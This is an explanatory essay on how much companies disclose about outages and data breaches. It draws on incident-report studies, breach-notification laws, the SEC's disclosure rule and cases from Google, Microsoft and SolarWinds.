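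## What collections of public incident reports show

Few companies explain an outage as fully as Cloudflare did in November 2025. Researchers who have collected hundreds of public reports find that many give no cause, and that even fairly good ones tend to leave out how engineers noticed and investigated the failure.

### How often companies name a cause

In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues studied outages at 32 popular internet services between 2009 and 2015, including Gmail, Netflix, Facebook and parts of Amazon's cloud. For each service and month, they searched the web for the service's name, the word "outage" and the date, then read the first 30 results. They collected 1,247 news articles and public postmortems about 597 unplanned outages, and recorded each outage's duration, cause and fix.

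Public reports stated no cause for 355 of the 597 outages, or 59%. Only 24% of the descriptions explained the repair, while 69% gave the length of the outage, which customers can time for themselves. All of these outages were big enough to attract public reports, so companies have probably explained their smaller failures even less often.

The other 242 outages had a total of 340 recorded causes, because an outage could have several. Upgrades were a cause in 54 outages, network failures in 52 and software bugs in 51. Human error appears in only 14, and Gunawi and colleagues note that studies 15 years earlier had found much higher rates. But the low count may be largely due to how companies word their reports. When a company blamed "a configuration problem", the researchers recorded only a configuration fault, since they couldn't tell whether a person or a program had set the wrong value.

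Big services keep spare servers, power supplies and network links so that no single failure can stop them. Gunawi and colleagues found that when these services went down anyway, some step in the recovery had often failed too. Monitoring missed the original fault, the software that should have switched to the backup had a bug, or the backup also broke, sometimes because it ran the same faulty code as the machine it was replacing. This was their most useful finding, and it depended on the minority of reports that were detailed, because a notice that gives only the cause of the first failure doesn't explain why the recovery failed.

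Counting reports can also make an open company look unreliable. One social network in the study averaged 23 outages a year, far more than any other service, mostly because the company announced so many of them itself. The researchers hid service names in their numerical results and warned readers not to rank the services.

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a later collection, gathers public reports of software incidents, from short status updates to full postmortems. Its 2021 report covered 1,803 incident reports from 598 organisations. About a quarter named a root cause, an even lower share than in the earlier collection. Some of the other writers may share Ilmo's objection to the term, so not naming one isn't necessarily a failing. Fewer than 1% of the reports dealt with near misses, which are failures stopped before they did any harm.

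### Why average repair times mislead

The 2021 VOID report also criticised mean time to repair, a popular statistic that companies calculate by dividing the total length of their outages by the number of outages. Because most outages are short and a few are extremely long, a falling mean is unreliable evidence that a company is getting better at fixing things, though many companies treat it as such. In the data that Gunawi and colleagues collected, the median outage lasted between 1.5 and 24 hours depending on the cause, but nearly every cause had produced at least one outage of more than 50 hours.

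Suppose Harbourline has ten outages in a year. Nine of them last 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, and the tenth lasts 20 hours. The mean is 144 minutes, although nine of the ten last 50 minutes or less. The next year, the nine short outages each take twice as long to fix, but the longest takes only eight hours, so the mean falls to 96 minutes. Harbourline's managers could announce that repairs had become a third faster, even though its engineers were slower in nine cases out of ten.

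The median, the middle value when the outages are ordered by length, rises from 27.5 to 55 minutes and gives a better idea of what happened. But it would hardly change if the worst outage lasted a week, and with only ten outages it makes more sense to look at all of them. The same caution applies to the mean time to detection that Medrano Llama wants companies to calculate, because one fault that goes unnoticed for months could outweigh dozens that engineers spotted within minutes.

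### What reports leave out about detection

For *Failures and Fixes*, Sillito and Kutomi (2020) needed reports that covered the whole of engineers' response to an incident. They skimmed reports from ten online lists of postmortems, in random order, until they had 15 that were suitable. A report had to be in English, concern an incident since 2015, and have enough detail on how the incident happened and how engineers detected, investigated and ended it. Finding the 15 took 584 reports, a success rate of under 3%. Some reports were rejected for their age or language, so the rate overstates how many lacked detail. But most of the reports explained the cause and the repair without detailing the detection and investigation. Like Adaptive Capacity Labs, Sillito and Kutomi attribute this to companies' wish to reassure users.

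This result seems to contradict the finding that most outages have no stated cause because the two studies started from different material. Gunawi and colleagues began with outages and looked for any explanation, while Sillito and Kutomi began with lists of postmortems that somebody had already picked as worth reading.

Sillito and Kutomi also interviewed eight engineers about 15 other incidents, which gives some idea of what the public reports are missing. They classed detection as late in 11 of the 15. In six, people noticed the problem without an automatic alarm. One company's web application failed because every new version left the old one on the server until the disk was full. A member of the team had been clearing them out by hand, and after he left, nobody knew the job existed. The engineers first suspected other causes, including DNS and suspicious traffic. A public report could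 truthfully give the cause as a full disk and leave out the manual cleanup, even though other companies might want to check whether they rely on similar habits.

Fifteen incidents are too few to show how common late detection is, and the engineers tended to choose memorable ones. But these incidents do suggest why the third and fourth of the six questions, on detection and the organisation's own mistakes, go unanswered so often. The answers are embarrassing, and customers who only want to know whether the service is working again don't need them.

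### What happened to the promised repairs

Readers can rarely check whether a company kept the promises in its postmortem. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, is an exception because it publishes its incident reports, its task tracker and the changes to its software. Pope and Sillito (2026) used these records to follow 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024 and their 1,362 action items.

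The researchers could not trace 411 of the 1,362 promised items, or 30%, because the reports linked them to no task or code change. Engineers may have done some of that work anyway, but an outsider cannot tell. Tracing the rest led to 810 public tasks. By spring 2025 Wikimedia's engineers had completed 72.6% of these tasks and abandoned 10.9%, usually because circumstances had changed and the work no longer seemed relevant. The remainder were still open. The 72.6% covers only the tasks that the researchers could trace, so the completion rate for all the promised items could be quite different.

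Pope and Sillito compared these repair tasks with a random sample of 492 other tasks at Wikimedia, of which engineers had completed 61.6%. The completion rate was higher for repairs, but much of the difference comes from ordinary tasks that turned out to be duplicates or invalid. Repairs also took longer to close, with a median of 68 days compared with 29 for ordinary tasks, and a quarter of the closed repairs took more than 447 days. These figures slightly understate the delays because they exclude tasks that were still open.

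Engineers had nonetheless treated the repairs as urgent. Almost a third started with one of the two highest priorities, compared with 12% of ordinary tasks. Tasks with the top priority, "Unbreak Now!", stayed open for a median of 12 hours, but there were few of them, and overall the researchers found no correlation between a task's priority and how long it stayed open. They read 33 tasks, mostly delayed ones, to find out why. Some needed a long investigation or an expert who wasn't available, some were put off for other work, and several had been forgotten.

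This makes Cloudflare's second outage easier to excuse, since a typical repair at Wikimedia would also have been unfinished after 17 days. But Wikimedia is a single, unusually open organisation, and a business with paying customers might finish its promised repairs faster or abandon more of them. A completed task also doesn't prove that the repair worked. Pope and Sillito followed each change only until it entered Wikimedia's code, and didn't check whether it reached the live service or prevented another incident.

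### Why one collection finds causes almost everywhere and another almost nowhere

Two collections from late 2026 seem to give opposite results. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) found root causes in 911 of 950 incident reports from cloud services, or 96%. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) reports that 95% of AI vendors' status reports give no root cause. This difference may not mean that cloud companies explain their failures and AI companies don't.

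Tran and colleagues were building a test of whether language models can work out the cause of an incident from a description of its effects, and they needed reports with known causes to check the answers against. They considered nine cloud services and dropped three (CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud) because most of their reports had too little detail. They also dropped Amazon's cloud, whose reports were excellent but numbered only 17. That left Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. A substantial portion of the reports from these five contained little more than an announcement that the problem was over, and the researchers removed those too. Of the remaining reports, 39 lack a cause, even though the stated rule was to exclude any report without one.

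Wu instead wanted to find out whether outages of AI services delay the release of new cryptocurrency trading software, so he needed to know when every outage began and ended, however little the provider had written about it. His AI Incident and Disruption Archive (AIDA) covers 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and nine Chinese AI platforms. He collected 8,189 reports, mainly from official status pages, with some postmortems, archived pages and news stories, and merged duplicates to get 5,868 incidents. For example, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had opened 35 hourly entries for a single outage in July 2026. Companies post entries like these while they are still trying to restore the service, when they may not know the cause.

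Suppose Harbourline has 100 incidents in a year, posts brief updates about 95 of them and publishes full postmortems on the other five. Wu's method would find a cause in 5% of its incidents. Tran and colleagues would exclude the brief updates and find a cause in 100% of the remaining incidents, although Harbourline's openness is the same in both cases.

| Collection | Reports or outages included | Share with a stated cause |
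|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | 950 reports from five cloud services, after removal of thin ones | 96% |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 597 outages covered by news or postmortems | 41% |
| VOID, 2021 | 1,803 public reports of many kinds | About 25% |
| Wu | AI vendors' status reports | 5% |

Selection probably matters more than the type of document. Tran and colleagues also took their reports from the cloud companies' status pages, where some companies post a proper explanation after an incident, but they discarded the pages without one. They don't say how many they discarded, so readers can't tell from their paper how often cloud companies explain their incidents. AI vendors may well be worse at it, but showing that would require applying the same rule to both groups.

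The 5% also limits what Wu can show about causes. Among longer disruptions at AI model developers with a stated cause, he attributes 27% to the cloud services the developers depend on, 20% to new releases or configuration changes and 19% to a lack of capacity. He counts 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours, so if only 5% of those had a stated cause, the percentages would rest on about 35 incidents. Vendors may also be more willing to give a cause when another company is responsible.

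A stated cause can also contain very little detail. Tran and colleagues include a report on delayed email at Gmail in April 2022, in which Google explained that engineers often change configurations to improve performance and that one such change had affected how Gmail handles traffic. This counts as a root cause, just as Cloudflare's explanation of its duplicated database columns does. Reports give less attention to future prevention than to causes, even in this selected group, where only 555 of the 950 include long-term measures.

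When a report omits the cause of an incident, readers can't easily guess it. Tran and colleagues gave three language models the titles and summaries of 125 incidents, without the causes, and judged 26% of the models' answers correct. In one incident, customers of Google's support service couldn't attach files to their requests. A model suggested a fault in a "backend service, API, or database", which is broad enough to cover most possible causes. The actual cause was a configuration change to a system that distributes traffic between servers. These weren't the strongest models of 2026, and a newer one might do better, but the same symptoms often fit several causes.

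### Missing incidents and missing breaches

All these researchers depend on what someone chose to publish. Gunawi and colleagues treat their outage counts as minimums because short or minor outages often go unreported. Near misses are even harder to study from outside because customers don't notice them or expect an explanation. A company's own staff can see far more. Microsoft's researchers have studied its internal incidents, including failures of its AI services, but outsiders can't examine the underlying records.

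None of these studies tested whether engineers at other companies learned anything from the reports. Gunawi and colleagues found that most types of cause appeared in nearly every year from 2009 to 2015. The industry may have kept repeating its mistakes, or services may have been growing and changing so fast that old problems came back in new forms. The researchers' own view is closer to the second explanation. To settle the question, someone would have to ask engineers which reports they had read and what they had changed afterwards.

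Breaches hardly appear in these collections. Gunawi and colleagues searched for the word "outage", so they would have missed any intruder who copied data without interrupting the service. Security problems, such as floods of traffic and a worm that spread through Twitter, account for 5% of the causes they recorded.

Separate collections cover breaches. The US Department of Health and Human Services publishes a list of health-data breaches that affected at least 500 people, with each organisation's name, the number of people affected and a broad category such as hacking or theft. The VERIS Community Database, which Verizon's security researchers started, sorts publicly known breaches by who was responsible, what methods they used and what they reached. Both are useful for counting breaches. But they draw on notices and news stories, and the notices have been including less detail about causes,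 so a researcher would struggle to repeat Pope and Sillito's work with them. The entries also seldom list promised repairs to follow up.

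## What advisories, breach notices and securities filings must say

When Cloudflare writes a postmortem, it decides what to include. After a breach, a company must follow rules from state and European lawmakers and the SEC, and a vendor that publishes an advisory usually follows a standard format. These rules mostly concern the harm and the remedy, and few require a company to explain how an intruder got in.

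### Security advisories

Most advisories refer to an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that the US government funds. A vendor usually writes the entries for its own products. It has to identify the affected product and versions, describe the flaw and link to a public reference. Most vendors also give a severity score from 0 to 10.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Harbourline Sync for Windows, versions 4.0 to 4.6 |
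| Type of weakness | Improper authentication |
| Severity | 8.1 out of 10 (high) |
| Description | An attacker on the same network could open a user's files without a password |
| Known attacks | None |
| Fix | Install version 4.7 |

An administrator can act on Harbourline's advisory within minutes. She learns what kind of mistake the programmers made, but Harbourline doesn't have to explain why its tests missed the flaw.

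Cloud companies install fixes on their own servers, so customers often have nothing to do, and for years they published few entries for such flaws. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would start publishing entries for the critical ones. One entry, from September 2025, covers a flaw in Entra ID, the service that controls logins to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft describes the flaw in one line as a way for an attacker to gain extra privileges, and tells customers that it has already fixed the flaw and they don't need to do anything.

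Dirk-jan Mollema, the researcher who found the flaw, published a much longer account about two weeks later. Microsoft's services used a kind of internal pass to act on behalf of users, and an old programming interface didn't properly check which organisation a pass came from. With a pass from his own test account, Mollema could have made himself an administrator of almost any organisation that used Entra ID. He could also have read another organisation's data without leaving a trace in its logs. Microsoft had found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw, but customers couldn't check this. Administrators could use the entry to decide what to install, but they couldn't have learned how the flaw worked from its description alone.

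### State and European breach laws

California passed the first state breach law in 2002. It required a company to notify residents if an unauthorized person had acquired, or had probably acquired, their unencrypted personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number. The law didn't specify what a notice had to contain until legislators added a list about ten years later. A notice must now include the types of data involved, the date of the breach if the company knows it, and a "general description" of what happened. On a plain reading, a company can satisfy the last requirement by writing that someone gained access to its network.

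All 50 states have a breach notification law, as do the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, according to Government Technology's *2025 Data Breach Report*. In 34 states, companies must also report to a state agency such as the attorney general's office. The number of affected people that triggers a report varies, from 250 in Oregon to 1,000 in Alabama. James Lee, who runs the Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit for victims of identity crime, told the magazine that a handful of states have detailed requirements but most don't require enough information. He said even states with strong laws often lack the means to enforce them.

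Massachusetts forbids companies from describing the nature of a breach in their letters to residents or saying how many residents it affects. Companies must report these details to state officials instead. Four states, including Massachusetts, together supplied more than half of 2025's notifications but publish only summaries of them, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects filings from more than a dozen states and the federal health department. Companies may therefore have told officials more than the public can see.

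Some states have set deadlines for breach notices. New York changed its law to require notice within 30 days of discovering a breach, and California enacted a 30-day limit in 2025. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that only about 10% of the breaches reported from 2020 to 2025 led to a notification within 30 days, and that the most common delay was 91 to 180 days. It counted from the date of the breach, but the new deadlines run from discovery, so more than 10% might have met them.

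The number of people affected by a breach can remain unclear even after dozens of filings. In December 2024, an intruder copied records from PowerSchool, which sells software to schools. Press reports suggested that the breach affected as many as 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers, but the filings that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse collected together confirmed fewer than 900,000 people. Many filings listed the number as unknown or counted only one state's residents, and PowerSchool didn't include school districts that kept the data on their own computers. PowerSchool's website about the breach had a timeline and answers to common questions, but no total.

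Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a company must report a breach of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The report must describe the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people and records involved, the likely consequences, and what the company has done or plans to do in response. If the company doesn't know all this within 72 hours, it can send the rest later. The company must tell the affected people only if the risk to them is high. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report, so that the regulator can check its decisions.

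European regulators therefore receive more than American consumers do, but they don't have to publish it. In its *2024 Data Breach Report* (2025), the Identity Theft Resource Center compares about 335 breach notifications a day in the EU with nine publicly reported compromises a day in the United States, and takes the gap as a sign that American companies report too few. That may well be true, but the comparison is weak evidence. The EU's definition of a breach also covers accidents such as an email to the wrong person, and the European figure counts reports to regulators, while the American one counts incidents that became public.

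California's breach notice law makes no exception for breaches that seem harmless. The center therefore goes too far when it writes that every American state lets the company decide whether disclosure is necessary, and that no notice is required if the company sees no risk to anyone. But even in California, the company makes the first judgement about whether an intruder acquired the data, and outsiders may never learn of a breach it decided not to report.

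### How many notices give a cause

The best-known evidence that notices have become vaguer comes from the Identity Theft Resource Center, which has tracked publicly reported data compromises since 2005. It records the "attack vector" of each compromise, meaning the method or mistake that led to it, such as phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving away passwords), ransomware or a lost laptop. Its *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 70% of notices in 2025 lacked this information. In 2020, nearly all notices included it.

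| Year | Compromises | With a cause | Without a cause | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,107 | 1,105 | 2 | Under 1% |
| 2021 | 1,859 | 1,737 | 122 | 7% |
| 2022 | 1,798 | 1,078 | 720 | 40% |
| 2023 | 3,202 | 1,752 | 1,450 | 45% |
| 2024 | 3,158 | 1,093 | 2,065 | 65% |
| 2025 | 3,322 | 998 | 2,324 | 70% |

In the first half of 2026, 76% of breach notices did not state a cause, the highest share on record, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026).

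A company counts as having given a cause even if it says only "ransomware" and doesn't explain how the criminals got in. But many of the notices classed as "without a cause" did contain some information. Of the 2,065 such notices in 2024, 1,756 concerned a cyberattack of an unspecified kind, 21 concerned an unspecified error by a person or system, and 288 gave no explanation at all.

Companies changing their habits may not be the whole explanation. In the table, the number of compromises with a stated cause was only about 10% lower in 2025 than in 2020, while the total had tripled. Some of the growth could have come from companies that once wouldn't have reported at all, or from state lists that contain no details. But between 2021 and 2022 the total barely changed, while the number with a stated cause fell by 659. More reporting can't easily explain that drop, though a change in how the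 organisation classified notices might.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had the letters for 1,647 breaches that companies reported in 2025, and only 17% mentioned a specific method of attack. Ransomware appeared in 111 letters and phishing in 105. Among the rest, the most common phrase was "suspicious activity", which 80% used. These figures confirm that most letters are now vague, but they don't show that letters were much better in 2020.

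Lee blames the courts for the change. In IT Brew's *ITRC breach report reveals lack of detailed breach reporting*, he says federal judges have ruled that people can't sue over a breach unless it actually harmed them. Lawyers have therefore advised companies to leave out anything the law doesn't require, since details could help a victim build a case. He doesn't name a ruling, but the timing fits *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, in which the Supreme Court tightened this requirement in June 2021. That doesn't prove the ruling caused the change, and companies already had reasons to fear lawsuits.

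### The SEC's rule for listed companies

The SEC adopted its incident-reporting rule in July 2023, and large companies had to comply from December of that year. A company must report an incident if it is material. Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A company therefore has to consider the harm to its reputation and customer relations as well as the immediate cost. The theft of a list of passwords might be material for one company but not for another.

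A company that doesn't yet know the impact when its filing is due must say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding out. The US Attorney General can delay a filing by up to 30 days, with possible extensions, if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Justice Department approved two delays for AT&T in 2024, after an intruder copied records of calls and texts involving nearly all its mobile customers. AT&T learned of the theft in April and filed in July.

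An instruction in the rule lets a company withhold specific or technical information about its planned response, its systems or possible vulnerabilities if disclosing it would impede its response or repairs. This is sensible while an intruder may still be inside the network. But the rule doesn't expressly require a company to explain the technical cause, so the exception matters less than it might seem. A company can leave the cause out even when publishing it would do no harm, unless the omission makes the rest of the filing misleading.

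Microsoft's filing of 19 January 2024 was one of the first under the rule. A week earlier, the company had discovered that hackers linked to a foreign government had copied messages from "a very small percentage of employee email accounts", including those of senior leaders. It reported approximately when the access began and ended, and wrote that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. In a blog post the same day, it explained that the hackers had got in through an old test account by trying common passwords. Engineers could learn from that detail, but the SEC had not asked for it. In March, Microsoft amended the filing to report that the hackers had used what they stole to reach some of its source code.

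Since Microsoft had not judged the incident material, Item 1.05 didn't strictly require it to file. In May 2024, SEC official Erik Gerding asked companies to use a different part of the form for incidents they hadn't judged material, so that investors wouldn't assume every incident reported under Item 1.05 was serious.

The Identity Theft Resource Center cites a study of the filings by the law firm Paul Hastings, which found that companies disclosed 60% more incidents after the rule took effect, but that fewer than 10% of the disclosures included details of the impact. This is a poor result for a rule that focuses on impact. Some of those companies may have filed before they knew the cost, and others may have concluded that there was no material impact to describe. The rule doesn't seem to have made listed companies more open in their breach notices either. Of the 133 listed companies that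 reported a cyberattack in 2024, 99 (74%) didn't specify the method, compared with 69% of private companies.

### SolarWinds and the penalties for misleading investors

A company can usually leave out the cause of a breach without breaking any rule, but it can be penalized for misleading investors about the breach. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program, and used it to enter some customers' systems. In October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four companies over how they had described related intrusions. The companies neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

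Unisys paid the SEC $4 million for describing the risk of a cyberattack as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. Avaya paid $1 million for telling investors that an intruder had accessed a limited number of emails when it knew the intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Check Point paid $995,000 for describing its risks in generic terms. Mimecast paid $990,000 for leaving out what kind of code the hackers had stolen and how many encrypted passwords and other credentials they had accessed. The SEC relied on older rules against misleading investors because the statements predated Item 1.05.

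The penalties were small for most of these companies, but the cases could have made vague statements riskier. Two of the five SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, arguing that the agency was judging the companies in hindsight and punishing them for leaving out details that weren't material. If companies responded by listing every detail, investors might struggle to find what mattered.

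The SEC had also sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in 2023. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claims about how SolarWinds had first reported the attack. He let the SEC continue with a fraud claim over an earlier statement on the company's website praising its security practices. In November 2025 the SEC dropped what remained, saying this didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The four settlements stand, but companies now have less reason to expect a similar case.

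According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), five banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05, with objections similar to those Peirce and Uyeda had already expressed. The associations argued, among other things, that criminals use the rule for extortion. This has happened at least once, in November 2023, when the ransomware group ALPHV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have attacked, hadn't reported the incident. The rule wasn't yet in force at the time.

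In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on reforming its disclosure rules. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) describes the reply from the American Bankers Association and four other groups. They again asked the SEC to repeal its cybersecurity disclosure rule and have companies go back to disclosing material incidents under its general principles. If the SEC kept the rule, they wanted legal protection for what companies wrote in their filings. The SEC doesn't appear to have decided by November 2026, so companies still have to file.

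### Whether the minimum has become the maximum

The table below compares the main required content with the six questions.

| Question | CVE entry | California notice | EU report to a regulator | SEC filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Not applicable without an incident | General description, and date if known | Nature of the breach | Material aspects of its nature, scope and timing |
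| Technical cause? | Description of the flaw | Not required | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |
| How did anyone detect it? | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| The organisation's mistakes? | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Who was affected? | Products and versions | Types of data | Approximate numbers and likely consequences | Material impact on the company |
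| What will change? | The fix, if there is one | Optional | Measures taken or proposed | Not required |

All of these rules set minimums, and apart from a few restrictions such as the one in Massachusetts, a company can add whatever it likes, as Microsoft did in its blog post. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of breach notices that gave a cause fell from nearly all to 30%, even though state laws didn't become weaker and several became stricter. If the organisation's count is roughly right, many companies used to say more than they had to and have since stopped.

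It is less clear that disclosure rules act as a ceiling on what companies report in securities filings. Investors had no comparable set of reports before the 2023 rule, so it may have added information even if the filings contain little detail. Vendors also have a practical reason to describe vulnerabilities in their advisories, because customers won't install a fix they don't know they need.

Lawmakers could require more. The Identity Theft Resource Center wants the law to make companies state the exact cause and explain in plain language what happened. Victims seem to want this too. In its survey, 75% asked for a plain list of the stolen data and a general explanation of how the breach occurred, Government Technology reports. Lee points to the federal rules for health data as a model. These require hospitals and insurers to tell patients briefly what happened, when the breach occurred,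 when it was discovered, and what the organisation is doing to prevent another. But a hospital can comply without saying which weakness the intruder used.

Such an explanation would mainly help engineers at other organisations, who are not the intended readers of notices under any of the breach laws described here. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie incident reporting to specific public purposes. If one purpose were to help other organisations avoid the same attack, lawmakers would have to require companies to disclose the cause, and probably let them wait until they had removed the intruder and fixed the flaw.

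## Why firms say less after a breach

Google had a worldwide outage and a breach in June 2025. On 12 June its cloud services failed for about three hours, and longer for some products. At some point that month, an intruder copied records from a database of business contacts that Google kept with Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers. Google published a full report on the outage about 30 hours after it began, but announced the breach on 5 August, in one short paragraph.

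### Google's two accounts

Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces the outage report along with Google's earlier status updates. On 29 May, Google's engineers had added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks each request against a customer's quota. They released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part could run only after someone added a certain kind of policy, so it went untested during the gradual release. When a policy with blank fields was added on 12 June, the program crashed everywhere.

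Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new feature had an off switch, which they applied everywhere within 40 minutes. But in Iowa, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, so full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google admitted that the code couldn't handle errors, that engineers should have turned the feature on gradually, and that the restarting programs should have waited for random intervals. Its status page had also gone down, which delayed the first public update by about an hour. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) points out that Google's account still leaves out the program's history, which readers would need to understand why the random waits were missing.

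Google reported the breach in a paragraph at the top of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025), a two-month-old post about criminals it calls UNC6040. These criminals phone a company's employees, trick them into giving access to its Salesforce data, and then demand money not to leak it. Google wrote that "similar" activity had affected one of its own databases, which held contact details and notes about small and medium businesses. According to The Hacker News' *Google Exposes Vishing Group UNC6040* (2025), Google said the intruder took publicly available information, such as business names and contact details.

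| Question | Outage | Salesforce breach |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Timeline in minutes | Copying of data in June, during "a small window of time" |
| Technical cause? | Blank fields in a policy, and code that couldn't handle them | Activity "similar" to attacks described in the same post |
| How did anyone detect it? | Speed of the response, but not what alerted staff | Not stated |
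| The organisation's mistakes? | Several, including the lack of error handling | Not stated |
| Who was affected? | Long list of products, no number of customers | Small and medium businesses, no number |
| What will change? | Seven changes, without deadlines | Unspecified "mitigations" |

The breach was much less serious than the outage, so it may have deserved a shorter account. Readers could guess the cause from the rest of the post, in which Google had explained the criminals' methods at length. But Google didn't say what its employee had done, or why its security controls had failed to stop an attack that its researchers understood well enough to warn others about. Its emails to affected customers apparently added little. BetaNews' *Salesforce attack exposed Google Ads customer data* quotes one in which Google again mentions only basic contact information and related notes.

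### Microsoft and the missing crash dump

Microsoft publishes a post-incident review after major outages of Azure, its cloud service, explaining what went wrong, how staff responded and what it will change. In its review of a network failure on 25 January 2023, Microsoft said that a command meant to change one router's address had made all the routers in its wide-area network recalculate their routes. Staff hadn't fully tested the command on that type of router.

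A few months later, hackers based in China, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, breached the company and read email at about 25 organisations, including US federal agencies, according to TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*. They had stolen a signing key, a secret that Microsoft used to verify logins to consumer accounts, and they used it to forge logins. The key should not have worked on government accounts.

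Microsoft gave a detailed explanation that September. Nodar (2023), in *How a Chinese threat actor got a Microsoft signing key*, quotes its statement that a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a "crash dump", a snapshot of the program's memory. Software should have removed any secrets from the snapshot, but a timing error left the key in it. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) adds that staff moved the crash dump to the company's ordinary corporate network, where the hackers later took over an engineer's account. Microsoft called this the most probable route rather than a confirmed one because it no longer had logs that could prove the theft. It also admitted that its scans had missed the key and that its email software hadn't checked what kind of key it was accepting.

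This answers most of the six questions, including the one about the company's own mistakes. In its *Storm-0558 Update*, the security company Wiz praised the transparency of Microsoft's post but thought it raised as many questions as it answered.

But Microsoft had never found a crash dump with the key in it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government had set up to study major incidents, investigated the breach. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the September post was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft described the correction as part of its "continued commitment to transparency and trust". The Board's report, published that spring, concluded that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It also found that the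 State Department had noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

### Attackers, investigators and police

Companies often worry that explaining a breach will help the next attacker. Knowing that Harbourline's database has a connection limit wouldn't help a criminal much, but a criminal who learned of a weakness in its login system might still be able to exploit it, at Harbourline or at another company with the same software. This is a good reason to wait until the company has removed the intruder and fixed the flaw, but a weaker reason to say nothing afterwards. Cloudflare described its 2017 Cloudbleed leak in detail once it had fixed the bug, and Mollema waited for Microsoft to fix the Entra ID flaw before he explained it.

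Companies are also less cautious about describing outages than breaches, even when the details could help someone cause another outage. In October 2026 a London data centre lost power, and Google Cloud published a long report two weeks later. It described the building's power supplies, gave the battery life as about five minutes and explained why a badly configured controller had failed to start the generators. Google had corrected that controller, but it was still checking sites with similar equipment and didn't expect to finish for another 11 days. It evidently considered the risk of sabotage small, and it may have been right, since far fewer people can cut a data centre's power cable than can try to exploit a weakness in a login page, which is open to anyone in the world.

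Breaches also take longer to investigate than outages. After an outage, engineers can usually look at the faulty code and often reproduce the failure. After a breach, they may find that the intruder deleted records, or entered so long ago that the logs no longer exist, as happened at Microsoft. A company that publishes quickly may therefore have to withdraw its explanation.

Companies can report on a breach before the investigation is finished, as they already do for outages. After a failure in February 2026, Google published a preliminary report with a warning that the information might change, and replaced it with a final one five days later. Microsoft could have done the same when it learned that its crash-dump theory was unproven. An unfinished investigation also can't explain why a company never publishes a fuller account. Google's only later additions to its Salesforce notice were two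 updates on 8 August about its progress in emailing those affected.

Some discretion protects other people. If a company named the affected customers, criminals could target them, and police may want time to watch an intruder who doesn't know anyone has noticed. But a company can explain how someone got in without naming its customers, and police rarely need it to stay silent forever. The Justice Department delayed AT&T's securities filing twice, for about two months in total.

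### Breaches that nobody outside can see

Customers notice an outage, but they usually can't see a breach, because copying a file doesn't stop anyone from using it. If nobody outside the company knows about a breach, the company doesn't have to reassure anyone, and publishing an explanation may create the bad publicity it hoped to avoid.

Companies can't always keep a breach secret. Laws often require them to disclose it, and criminals who want a ransom may threaten to publish the stolen data. *Google reveals it became one of the Salesforce attack victims in June* (2025) describes how the Salesforce attackers did this. Customers also sometimes detect a breach, as the State Department did.

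Invisibility also explains silence better than it explains vagueness. By announcing its breach, Google had already accepted the bad publicity, but outsiders still couldn't check what it told them. After an outage, customers can compare the company's timeline with their own logs, and monitoring companies such as ThousandEyes publish their measurements. After Microsoft's breach, nobody outside the company could look for the crash dump, and the explanation stayed up for six months. A vague breach notice may therefore attract fewer awkward questions than a vague postmortem would.

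### When a written report becomes evidence

In the United States, people who sue a company can usually demand relevant documents from it through a process called discovery. Two legal rules let the company withhold some of them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with experts the lawyers hire to help them. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers or their experts prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. An ordinary technical report has neither protection, so companies put lawyers in charge of investigating breaches, hoping to get one or both. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

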